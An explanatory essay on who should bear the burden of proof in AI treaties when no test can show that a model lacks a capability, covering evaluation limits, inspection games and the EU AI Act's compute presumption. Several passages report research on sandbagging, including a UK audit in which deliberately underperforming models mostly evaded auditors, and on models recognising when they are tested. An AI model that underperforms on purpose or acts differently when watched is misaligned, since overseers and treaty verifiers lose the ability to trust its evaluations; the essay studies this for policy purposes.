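# Burden of proof in AI treaties when the absence of a capability cannot be verified

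## Why can no one prove that an AI system lacks a capability?

An AI treaty would be an agreement between states about how they build or use artificial intelligence. No treaty in force limits what AI systems may be able to do. Researchers have outlined such treaties because some capabilities, such as helping terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction or attacking computer networks, alarm governments whoever holds them. The simplest version is a capability ceiling, a limit on what a state's AI systems can do, which the treaty sets or the state declares for itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives two examples of technical rules that states might want to check: a limit on the number of computing operations used to train a model, and a limit on a model's score on a test of a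 particular risk.

The state that must show compliance is the prover, and the state or body that judges compliance is the verifier. In a treaty between rivals, each side is both. Inspectors can verify a count of declared missiles by finding them, but to verify a ceiling on capability they must establish that an AI system lacks any capability above it. If nobody can prove that, the treaty needs a burden of proof, a rule for which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

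### What a failed test leaves open

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which developers produce by running huge amounts of text and other data through specialised chips, a process called training. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so there is no specification that lists them for an inspector. People find out what a model can do by giving it tasks.

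If an evaluator asks a model to break into a practice network and the model succeeds, the result establishes a lower bound, because it shows that the model can do at least this much. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have needed a better prompt, more attempts, or a tool that the evaluator did not supply, or it may have held back. An upper bound is a claim that a system cannot do more than a stated amount however hard anyone tries, so proving one would require ruling out many approaches that no evaluator has tried. Even a thousand failures make the claim more plausible without proving it.

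Part of the difficulty is the meaning of "capability". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A test records what the system did, but a capability concerns what the system would do under conditions the test may not have met. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) uses the term "inability argument" for the claim that a model is safe because it could not carry out a dangerous action even if it had the motive and nothing else stood in its way. This argument holds only if the model was doing its best during the test.

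*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability", which leaves open the possibility that better tests could do so. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, thinks that part of the problem is permanent. He treats it as widely accepted that tests can establish only a lower bound on capability, and quotes Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who wrote that evaluations face "an inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities". Mahran looks for the cause in the evaluator, whereas the usual explanation is that the model has not been pushed hard enough.

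Mahran's argument starts from what an agent can tell apart. An agent's partition groups all possible inputs so that two inputs share a group when the agent cannot distinguish them. One agent is at least as sharp as another when each of its groups fits inside a single group of the other's. As a rough analogy, a candidate who can tell red from green can work out which cards look alike to a colour-blind examiner and answer as a colour-blind person would, without being detected. A colour-blind candidate cannot fool an examiner with full colour vision, because he gives the same answer to two cards that look the same to him, and an examiner who shows him both will notice. Mahran proves formally that a candidate can hide sharpness above the examiner's level but not a shortfall below it, so a pass establishes a minimum level of sharpness but not a maximum. Pressing the candidate harder does not raise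 that minimum. Using a sharper examiner does, but for the most advanced system in existence there may be no examiner sharp enough.

The proof comes from a single-author preprint and covers less than its conclusion might suggest. It concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which a task may require but which does not guarantee that the task gets done. It also assumes that the candidate can hide this ability perfectly, because it knows how the examiner perceives and can compute which answers to give. Real concealment may be less careful, and a more perceptive examiner can help detect it. Within these limits, the proof still supports the claim that behavioural tests can establish that a model lacks an ability only if the model cooperates. This is awkward for a treaty because the party under inspection is the one that trained the model.

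### A claim about a model and a claim about a state

To find that a state is below the ceiling, a verifier has to establish both that its declared models lack the capability and that it has no other model with it. Even perfect tests of every declared model would not reveal what a model in an undeclared building can do, and an inspector who accounted for every chip in the country would still not know what the declared models can do.

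Baker and colleagues' framework separates declared from undeclared uses of large-scale computing. For declared uses, the verifier checks that models and their outputs were produced as the state claims, and that the test results are valid. For undeclared uses, it checks that activity at known AI data centres has been accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

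A claim that a declared model lacks a capability can be wrong because of weak elicitation, meaning that evaluators did not draw out the best performance the system is capable of. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that evaluators may lack resources or access, and that some elicitation techniques may not have been discovered yet. The claim can also be wrong because of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, either by the system itself or arranged by its developer. The report says that a verification regime might want proof that elicitation was sufficient, even against sandbagging, but that such proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

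A model can also change after it is tested. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often modify a model between the version that outside testers see and the version that customers get. Further training can add abilities that the tested version did not have. Tools can change the result without any change to the weights. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong of safety testing at the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that reached a 427-fold speed-up on a task whose threshold was 100-fold. It did so with one experimental scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). The score measured the model and the scaffold together, so an inspector who tested the same weights in plainer software would have been measuring a different system.

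According to the same account, Anthropic describes itself as in a "gray zone" where it can no longer straightforwardly rule out the degree of autonomy the tests covered, and its judgement now rests mainly on an internal survey of 16 people and on qualitative impressions. This account is second-hand and comes from a critic. If it is right, a company with full access to its own model could not settle the question by testing, and a foreign inspector will usually have less access.

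Testing cannot prove that a state has no other model, because a hidden model is never tested. Scher and Thiergart expect covert data centres to be hard to find and would rather track chips from the factory onwards. They also warn that developers may learn to spread one large training run over many sites, so facilities with about 5,000 chips each could matter.

### What happened when testers looked for concealment

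The most direct evidence on sandbagging comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models for a blue team to audit. The red team trained two of them to score at least ten percentage points below their true ability on at least one test, and could demonstrate this gap to the referee. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

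The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It put the chance that each honest model was sandbagging above 90 per cent, and the only model it recommended deploying was one of the two real sandbaggers. In a second phase, with 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two of the five correctly. It caught the sandbagger it had missed and cleared one of the honest models, but its estimate for the other sandbagger, which it had flagged the first time, fell below the threshold.

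Those scores probably understate how well further training works. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The blue team ran out of time before it could use the method everywhere, and Taylor and colleagues think it would likely have got two more models right if it had. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so a jump in performance did not show that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious defect for a treaty, because a compliant state could be accused on the basis of such a jump.

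The study is also small. It involved one blue team, both sandbaggers came from the same base model, and the tests all had clear right answers, so Taylor and colleagues offer no detection rates. They add that because the red team directly trained the models to underperform, these models may not resemble one that develops its own reasons to underperform. That caveat matters less for a treaty, because the set-up was meant to represent a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators, and a state in breach of a capability ceiling would be in the same position.

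The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary for general readers, reports results that can be grouped by the access each method needs. Methods with outside access, meaning they used only the model's answers, did very little to separate sandbaggers, which hide their abilities, from honest models. Partial access, to the activity inside the model, gave better signals, but the red team could still confuse them. Training the model further, which requires full access, recovered the hidden ability every time, but outside testers often do not have that access. Training also may not carry over to messy, open-ended tasks, where it is hard to produce a perfect demonstration for the model to learn from. Many of the abilities that matter for a treaty look more like those tasks than like an exam.

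A model that underperforms only when tested must be able to recognise a test, and models are getting better at this. In *EvalDetectBench*, a joint project of the research programme LASR Labs and the AI Security Institute, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, where scores went from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI.

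Models show this ability when asked the question. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models consider it unprompted or act on the answer, and their method assumes that models reply honestly, which they say nobody has tested. As evidence of unprompted awareness, they cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate at which the model remarked that it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. A model that does not mention a test may still have detected it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six openly available models and found an internal signal in each that separated test prompts from ordinary conversation, scoring above 0.7 on the same kind of measure. Yet in at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers, a second model acting as judge found no sign that the model thought it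 was being tested.

An AI system can recognise a test without faking its results, and the evidence that recognition leads to faking is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models act much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. Rising scores on tests of awareness therefore do not mean that most results on record are false.

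Doubt alone may be enough to make a test result unusable to a verifier. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* appears to describe the same episode and names the evaluator as Apollo Research, which specializes in testing AI systems for deception. The assessment concerned the model's conduct, not the limits of its abilities, so the case does not transfer directly to proving that a capability is absent. But a treaty inspector in that position could report neither compliance nor a violation.

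### Why presence is easier to prove than absence

States also face this problem outside model testing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) describes it as an asymmetric burden of proof. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, much as it can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one. No such demonstration can show that it lacks a capability. It can open its declared sites and records and give a highly credible account of what one research team does, but it will struggle to show that no other team exists. Domestic laws against the forbidden work, and even prosecutions under them, do not show that the state is not doing the work itself somewhere else.

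Harack and colleagues describe three partial remedies used in verification. First, inspectors base their checks on declarations, because a list of declared sites, objects and people is finite and contains concrete claims that they can test. Second, they look for omissions and inconsistencies in the declarations, both to catch cheating and to discourage it. Third, they track the use of an input that exists in a known and limited quantity, which for AI is computing power. The more of it that declared and permitted work has demonstrably used, the less remains for anything else.

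All of these remedies replace a question about absence with one about presence, and the accounting remedy goes furthest. In a hypothetical case, a state has 100,000 advanced chips and can show what 96,000 of them did all year. A forbidden project within that stock then ran on at most 4,000 chips. This is a useful upper bound on the project's size, but it does not limit the abilities of the resulting system. Harack and colleagues expect that algorithmic progress may be rapid, in which case the same 4,000 chips would produce more capability each year.

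The count can also be wrong. A state might make chips in secret. However, as Harack and colleagues point out, the money and skilled people it puts into known production are not available for hidden production, so a verifier could at least estimate how much hidden production there might be. Honest declarations can also be inaccurate. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares a training run of 10^25 operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. That declaration omits a third of the operations performed.

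Complete accounts would limit what a state could have built in secret, but the inspector would be no surer what the declared model could do with better prompts, other tools or another month of training.

Harack and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. They can be optimistic because they do not require certainty, which earlier arms control agreements did not require either. They quote George Shultz, the US Secretary of State, who told Congress in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" while defending the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. He still thought the treaty's layers of procedures were enough for effective verification.

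### Burden, standard and presumption

Lawyers have terms for deciding under this sort of doubt, which an ordinary dispute can illustrate. Suppose a landlord mails a notice of a rent increase, and the tenant says it never came. The tenant has no evidence to show, because a letter that doesn't arrive leaves none. A state under a capability ceiling is in much the same position when it tries to prove that its AI system lacks a capability.

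The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. If the landlord bears it and neither he nor the tenant can produce evidence, the old rent stands. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. In a civil dispute like this one, a claim usually only has to be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A rebuttable presumption is something the court treats as true until the other side brings enough evidence against it. For example, courts in several countries presume that a properly addressed letter arrived if it was posted. The landlord then only has to prove that he posted the letter, for which he may have a receipt, and the tenant loses unless she can produce evidence that it didn't arrive, such as a postal record of delivery to the wrong house.

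If a treaty places the burden of proof on the prover, a state that cannot show that its systems are below the capability ceiling is treated as being above it. If the verifier bears the burden, the state is treated as compliant until someone shows that it has the capability, which requires only a lower bound. The standard of proof matters as much as the burden. If a treaty required the prover to establish an upper bound beyond reasonable doubt, honest states would fail along with dishonest ones. Whether such a requirement is ever justified depends on how the harm from a false accusation compares with the harm from a missed violation.

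A presumption can also rest on something narrower than the capability, such as a refusal to cooperate with verification, which a verifier can at least see. Baker and colleagues observe that a state in breach might refuse to cooperate, and that a treaty could presume a violation from the refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a breach.

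## How do the costs of being wrong set the default?

A verifier that must decide on incomplete evidence may falsely accuse a compliant state or miss a violation. A stricter verifier misses fewer violations but accuses more innocent states, so setting the burden of proof means choosing which mistake to risk. That choice depends on how bad each mistake would be.

### From two costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that a state has crossed the capability ceiling. Let F be the harm of a false accusation, meaning how much worse it is to act against a compliant state than to accept it as compliant. Let M be the harm of a missed violation, meaning how much worse it is to accept a violator as compliant than to act against it.

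A verifier that accuses is wrong with probability 1 − p, so accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. A verifier that accepts the state is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is the cheaper course when p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for finding a violation is a probability of 50 per cent, the ordinary civil standard. If a false accusation is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, which is closer to the criminal standard. Governments that worry about dangerous AI will probably consider a missed violation worse. If it is 20 times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 2 per cent.

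When costs set the default, only the ratio between the cost of a false accusation and the cost of a missed violation matters. High stakes are the usual reason for demanding strong proof in criminal trials, but Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes also make wrongful acquittals worse, and that multiplying both costs by the same factor does not change how they compare. So knowing that a false accusation could start a war, or that a missed violation could end in disaster, is not enough to decide where a treaty should put the burden without comparing the two.

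Kaplow's model for this is medicine. A doctor deciding whether to operate considers how likely the patient is to be ill, how much surgery would help a sick patient and how much it would harm a healthy one, rather than asking only whether illness is more likely than not. Kaplow thinks legal rules that control future conduct, such as licences for nuclear power plants, should work in much the same way. Their threshold should reflect how common harmful cases are, how strongly the evidence points to harm, and the stakes on each side. A capability ceiling resembles a licensing rule because it is meant to stop a dangerous system from existing, so the threshold formula fits it. But a treaty is also meant to deter, and Kaplow reaches a different answer for rules that deter.

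### One state, one inspection

Suppose a verifier thinks, before inspecting, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a state is in violation. The inspection raises an alarm for 60 per cent of violators (the detection rate) and 5 per cent of compliant states (the false-alarm rate). These numbers are invented because the UK sandbagging audit was too small to provide real ones.

Among 10,000 states in the same position, 500 would be violators and 9,500 compliant. The inspection would flag 300 of the violators and miss 200, and it would flag 475 of the compliant states and clear 9,025. So 300 of the 775 flagged states would be violators, and a flag raises the probability of a violation from 5 per cent to about 39 per cent. Of the 9,225 cleared states, 200 would be violators, so a clean result lowers the probability only to about 2.2 per cent.

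Whether 2.2 per cent is low enough depends on the costs. If M is 20 times F, the threshold is 4.8 per cent and the verifier accepts the state. If M is 50 times F, the threshold is 2 per cent, and the same state with the same clean result stays under suspicion.

The default also follows from these numbers. Before any inspection, the probability of a violation is 5 per cent, just above the 4.8 per cent threshold, so the state bears the burden of proof. The verifier should presume a violation until the state passes an inspection. If M were only 10 times F, the threshold would be about 9 per cent, and the verifier should presume compliance until an inspection raises an alarm. If M is 50 times F, the state bears the burden but cannot meet it with this inspection, because the detection rate would have to reach about 64 per cent for a clean result to bring the probability of a violation below the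 threshold of about 2 per cent.

A clean result from a weaker inspection is very little evidence of compliance. With a detection rate of 20 per cent, the inspection misses 400 of the 500 violators, and a clean result lowers suspicion only slightly, to about 4.2 per cent. This may be closer to the real case. Baker and colleagues reason that a verification regime detects violations about as well as its weakest part does, since a state that wants to hide something will take the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it. They note that this ignores practical obstacles, such as one route costing much more than another, and the possibility of spreading many small violations over several routes. Still, if inspectors would catch 60 per cent of dangerous declared models but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, 20 per cent is the more realistic figure for the whole regime.

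Repeated inspections help if their errors are independent. At a 60 per cent detection rate, two clean results bring suspicion down to about 0.9 per cent, which would satisfy even the verifier with the 2 per cent threshold. At a 20 per cent detection rate, it takes six. But inspectors who miss a hidden site because they don't know it exists will probably miss it again next year, so a second clean result adds almost nothing.

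### What to do with an alarm

Of the 775 flagged states in the example, 475 are innocent. Under the rule, the verifier should still treat all 775 as violators, because 39 per cent of them are, which is far above both the 4.8 and 2 per cent thresholds. That is uncomfortable if "treat as a violator" means sanctions, but less so if it means a further check. The formula leaves out that option because it allows only two courses of action.

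*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) shows how a second inspection can resolve false positives. The treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and the paper proposes inspection craft that would use a beam to check satellites for warheads. The example design has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a single warhead anywhere in a constellation of satellites and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand for each test. At most about ten false positives are expected, and each would lead to a second inspection, closer to the satellite or with a higher dose, which can establish unambiguously that there is no warhead.

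The secondary inspection has to be much better than the first, though. If the AI verifier in the example repeats its inspection after an alarm and gets a clean result, suspicion falls from 39 per cent to about 21, still far above either threshold. The second inspection would need a detection rate of about 92.5 per cent to clear the state at the 4.8 per cent threshold, and about 97 per cent at the 2 per cent threshold. The satellite inspectors can improve their second inspection by flying closer. For AI, the nearest equivalent is further training, which in the UK audit could make honest models look suspicious too.

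False alarms also add up. If a compliant state faces a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, its chance of going ten years without one is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. So it has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. At one in a thousand per year, that chance would be about 1 per cent.

Capping the false-alarm rate makes an alarm less sensitive, so it misses more violations, and the inspected party may be able to make this worse. *Cerium ruthenium low-energy antineutrino measurements for safeguarding military naval reactors* (2021) examines a case in which inspectors use particle detectors to find out whether a country has diverted nuclear material from its naval reactors, and must keep false positives below 5 per cent. The country can choose an arrangement that makes an innocent reading as confusing as possible, which forces the inspectors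 to set their alarm threshold as high as possible and lowers their chance of detecting a diversion. A state under an AI treaty could try something similar, for instance by giving its honest models odd behaviours, as the red team did in the UK audit.

### When the state knows the rule

A state can take the inspection rules into account when it decides whether to cheat, but so far the 5 per cent has been treated as fixed, like the chance that a patient has a disease. The branch of game theory that deals with this choice is called inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of the field, traces it to arms control problems of the 1960s and presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which someone with interests of their own chooses which hypothesis is true.

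Call the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. Let G be what the state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, and S the penalty it suffers when the verifier treats it as a violator, rightly or wrongly. A state that complies loses S only through a false alarm, so on average it loses f × S. A state that cheats gains G when the inspectors miss it and loses S when they don't, for an average of (1 − d) × G − d × S. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

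(d − f) × S ≥ (1 − d) × G

The left side is the extra punishment that cheating brings. Deterrence depends on the difference between the two rates, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less to lose by cheating.

With G = 1, S = 4 and the 60 per cent detection rate, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent gives 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 on the left and 0.4 on the right, so the state does better by complying. If the false-alarm rate rises to 55 per cent, the left side falls to 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, and the state does better by cheating. Inspectors catch the same share of violators as before and the penalty is unchanged, but they would now punish the state almost as often if it complied.

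Kaplow gives an extreme example. Suppose police put parking tickets on cars at random, whether or not the driver has paid the meter, and courts uphold half of the tickets by tossing a coin. Nobody would pay the meter, because paying wouldn't protect them from a ticket. Every driver punished would then deserve it, but the system would have no effect on behaviour.

The strict threshold from the example runs into the same trouble. If M is 50 times F, the verifier judges a state to be a violator whether or not the inspection flags it. If the punishment is also the same in both cases, the inspection has no effect on what happens to the state. The state then gains nothing by complying, and any benefit it can keep from a forbidden system is a reason to cheat. A verifier with a low threshold needs better inspections or milder measures for states that pass them, or its caution will lead states to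 violate the treaty.

The condition is a special case of a more general one in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992), which gives a false alarm its own cost to the inspected state, lower than the cost of getting caught. If a false alarm in the example costs the state 1 instead of 4, then even a 55 per cent false-alarm rate costs a compliant state only 0.55 on average. Cheating would cost it 2, so complying is again the better choice.

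So a treaty can tolerate many false alarms if an innocent state can easily clear itself. In *Inspection Games over Time*, a monograph written for a German programme that supports nuclear inspection, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) assume in their models that the parties resolve every false alarm unambiguously at a fixed cost. A state accused under an AI treaty may be unable to clear itself, for the same reasons that absence is hard to prove. If so, a false alarm harms it about as much as a true one, and the harsher condition applies.

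### Why the verifier has to commit in advance

A second problem with deciding each case by the threshold formula is that it can undermine deterrence. Suppose deterrence works so well that only one state in a thousand cheats. An alarm from the same inspection then raises the probability of cheating to only about 1.2 per cent, which is below even the 2 per cent threshold. A verifier that follows the formula would correctly dismiss the alarm as almost certainly false. But a state that foresees this can cheat without fear of the inspection, so deterrence collapses.

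The literature's answer is inspector leadership, in which the inspector announces its procedure beforehand and sticks to it. Avenhaus and Krieger observe that an inspector can credibly do this, while a state that intends to cheat can hardly announce its plan. They add that where false alarms are unavoidable, an announced procedure can induce compliance that would not otherwise occur. A treaty is a natural way to make this commitment because it can specify the response to an alarm before anyone knows which state will trigger one. The parties would have to accept that, if the treaty works, most of the alarms they act on will be false. Kaplow similarly notes that where the law deters nearly all harmful acts, few guilty people are left for courts to convict, so most findings of liability may be mistakes.

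The opposite error is also possible. At the 20 per cent detection rate, a clean result left suspicion at 4.2 per cent, so the verifier with a 4.8 per cent threshold would accept the state. But the compliance condition fails at that rate, because (0.20 − 0.05) × 4 is 0.6, which is less than (1 − 0.20) × 1, or 0.8. A state with these payoffs would do better by cheating. The verifier accepts it only because of the 5 per cent prior, which makes little sense for a state that knows it has a good reason to cheat. Anyone who uses the threshold formula should check the compliance condition first and raise the prior if it fails.

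How long a violation lasts also matters. In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's simplest models, a state gains something for every period in which its violation goes undetected. Inspectors can visit once, on one of three possible dates, and a final inspection at the end of the fourth period is certain to find any violation. For the state to comply, the penalty must exceed about 1.8 times the gain per period if the visit never misses a violation, and 4 times if it always misses. A large enough penalty deters cheating even when the visit is useless, because the final inspection limits how long cheating can last. Nuclear inspectors can approximate such an inspection by checking a facility's whole physical inventory. An AI treaty has no comparable inspection, so the gain from cheating has no such limit.

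### Whose numbers?

All of this depends on a prior, and rivals will not agree on one. The table shows what the same inspection, with a 60 per cent detection rate and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would mean to verifiers who start with different levels of suspicion.

| Suspicion before inspection | After an alarm | After a clean result | Clean state if M is 20 × F | Clean state if M is 50 × F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
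| 1% | 11% | 0.4% | accepted | accepted |
| 5% | 39% | 2.2% | accepted | suspected |
| 10% | 57% | 4.5% | accepted | suspected |
| 20% | 75% | 9.5% | suspected | suspected |

A small difference in the verifier's starting probability of cheating can change the verdict. When M is 50 times F, a verifier who starts at 4.5 per cent accepts a clean state and one who starts at 5 per cent does not, and no intelligence service can estimate the probability precisely enough to distinguish the two. Experience from existing regimes suggests starting low, since inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, according to *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on verification theory. But those parties had signed agreements under which they stood to gain different things from cheating, and a rival government is unlikely to accept their record as evidence about its adversary.

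The parties will also disagree about F and M, so they can reach different verdicts even when both apply the formula correctly. The accused state bears most of the cost of a false accusation, and its rivals bear most of the cost of a missed violation. An accused state that rates the two mistakes as equally bad has a threshold of 50 per cent, and will regard the 39 per cent probability of a violation after an alarm as grounds for acquittal. A rival with a threshold of 2 per cent will regard the 2.2 per cent probability after a clean result as grounds for suspicion.

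Scholars are also divided. The naval reactor study treats a false positive as much less costly than a missed diversion. *Inspector Leadership* maintains that avoiding false alarms is clearly in both sides' interest. Avenhaus and Krieger write that false alarms in international safeguards may have serious consequences for both the inspectors and the inspected, so the rate should not simply be set by convention, as it is in medical research. The two positions are compatible, since a false alarm can be costly and still much less costly than a missed violation. It is hard to say how much less, especially because F, the cost of a false alarm, ranges from a diplomatic quarrel to an invasion like that of Iraq in 2003.

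In a treaty between two rivals, a government that insists on a very low threshold for its rival must accept the same threshold itself. That should push both towards a moderate ratio, unless one is much more confident than the other of passing inspections or of hiding violations from inspectors.

The payoffs in the compliance condition are no more certain. Avenhaus and Krieger concede that analysts can often estimate them "only very roughly or not at all". In many of their models, the best inspection plan against a state that cheats also works for one that can be deterred, so inspectors can choose a plan without knowing which kind of state they face. But they still can't tell whether the plan will deter it. No single detection rate suits every state, because states gain different amounts from cheating. The statistician Carl Bennett remarked that officials at the International Atomic Energy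 Agency, which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem" when they tried to set a common rate.

For AI treaties, even the penalty for a violation is unspecified. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers detection but does not specify what response should follow or what response would deter violations. Without some value for the penalty, nobody can say whether a given detection rate is high enough.

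### When cheating could be decisive

The compliance condition requires a detection rate of (G + f × S) / (G + S). With a penalty of 4 and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the required rate is 24 per cent for a gain of 1, 73 per cent for a gain of 10 and 96 per cent for a gain of 100. The inspection in the example, at 60 per cent, deters only states that stand to gain less than 5.5. If being first to very powerful AI would give a state a lasting advantage, the gain could be far larger than any penalty that others could impose, and the required detection rate would approach 100 per cent. A detection rate of 24 per cent deters a state whose gain is 1, but if the verifier has underestimated the gain and the state cheats, it will escape detection about three times in four.

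A decisive breakout undermines the penalty too. Other states impose S, and they may be unable to do so once the violator is far enough ahead, so only violations that inspectors detect in time should count towards d. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development by two rival powers, each of which restarts its own programme if it discovers the other cheating in time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less and less time to respond. Deterring cheating therefore takes more monitoring each month. In Gan's example the agreement can hold for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. The payoffs are assumptions, as Gan acknowledges, so the exact durations matter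 less than the conclusion that a detection rate high enough to deter cheating when a treaty begins may be too low two years later.

Others doubt that the gain from cheating is so large. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on verification hardware built into AI chips, counts only the increase in a state's chance of winning the race as the gain, and weighs it against the risk reduction that both sides lose when the agreement breaks down. A verified agreement would probably make it harder for a cheat to build a large lead, so on this view verification lowers G as well as raising d.

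*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), goes further and rejects the premise that each state wants to cheat. It describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers mutual restraint to racing and would abandon restraint only if it believed its rival was doing so. A state therefore never needs to be certain of its rival's restraint, and the better mutual restraint is for each side compared with racing, the less confidence it needs. Verification need not be perfect, because G is in effect negative for a state that trusts its rival.

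The answer depends on whether governments see the race this way, which a verifier can't observe from outside. A state that expects to control a superintelligence and keep it safe has a large G. A state that expects the race to end in catastrophe for everyone has a G of zero, but it endangers a treaty because it may wrongly conclude that the other side has already broken it. False alarms are the more dangerous error for this second state, since a few of them could persuade it to start the race it wanted to avoid.

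## What if a state is presumed to have a capability until it shows otherwise?

The strictest default treats a state as having a forbidden capability until the state shows that it doesn't. Under the threshold formula, this rule is the better choice when a missed violation is much worse than a false accusation. No treaty applies it to AI. The closest working version is a European Union law that binds companies, and the closest proposal is a draft treaty that would switch off computer chips when inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing. Some AI developers apply a version to themselves by adding safeguards once their tests no longer rule out a dangerous capability.

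### From trigger to verdict

A verifier has no reason to presume that every state has every capability, so the rule needs a trigger, an observable fact that makes the capability likely enough to shift the burden. Computing power is the easiest trigger to check, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, but a huge run may still produce a mediocre model. Scores on related tasks are more direct evidence. If a model breaks into practice networks of moderate difficulty, the verifier could presume that it can attack well-defended ones, although a state can deliberately lower its model's scores. The trigger might also be a refusal of access, which Baker and colleagues suggested treating as evidence of a violation, but an honest state may also refuse if the site holds military secrets.

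Once a state meets the trigger, it can try to rebut the presumption, for example by letting inspectors repeat its tests, opening its training records, accounting for the chips concerned, or deleting the model in front of witnesses. Legal presumptions differ in how strong a rebuttal they require. Some end once the other side produces credible contrary evidence, while others stand until the other side persuades the court that they are wrong. The first kind would be nearly useless for AI, because any state can produce a test that its model fails. The second may be impossible to overcome, because no number of failed tests establishes an upper bound on what the model can do. A workable rule has to fall somewhere between the two.

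Someone must then judge the rebuttal, and the treaty must specify what the state may do with its system in the meantime. If the state can carry on as normal, it gains from delay. If it must stop everything, the presumption works like a penalty on compliant states too, which weakens deterrence.

### The EU's presumption at 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators cannot easily measure that, so the law uses training computation as a proxy. Under Article 51 of the Act, a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds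 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider (the company that supplies the model under its own name) must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so this duty can arise before training ends. The notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks". The Commission must reject the arguments if they fall short and the provider has not demonstrated its claim.

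The European Commission expects the provider to produce the evidence, including actual or forecast benchmark results and ideally details of the model's design, its training data and the tools it is likely to use. Safeguards do not count in the provider's favour, because a dangerous model remains dangerous even behind a good filter. The Commission also asks for arguments that clearly call the presumption into question, which sounds easier to satisfy than a duty to "demonstrate". Its reading is not binding, and it acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

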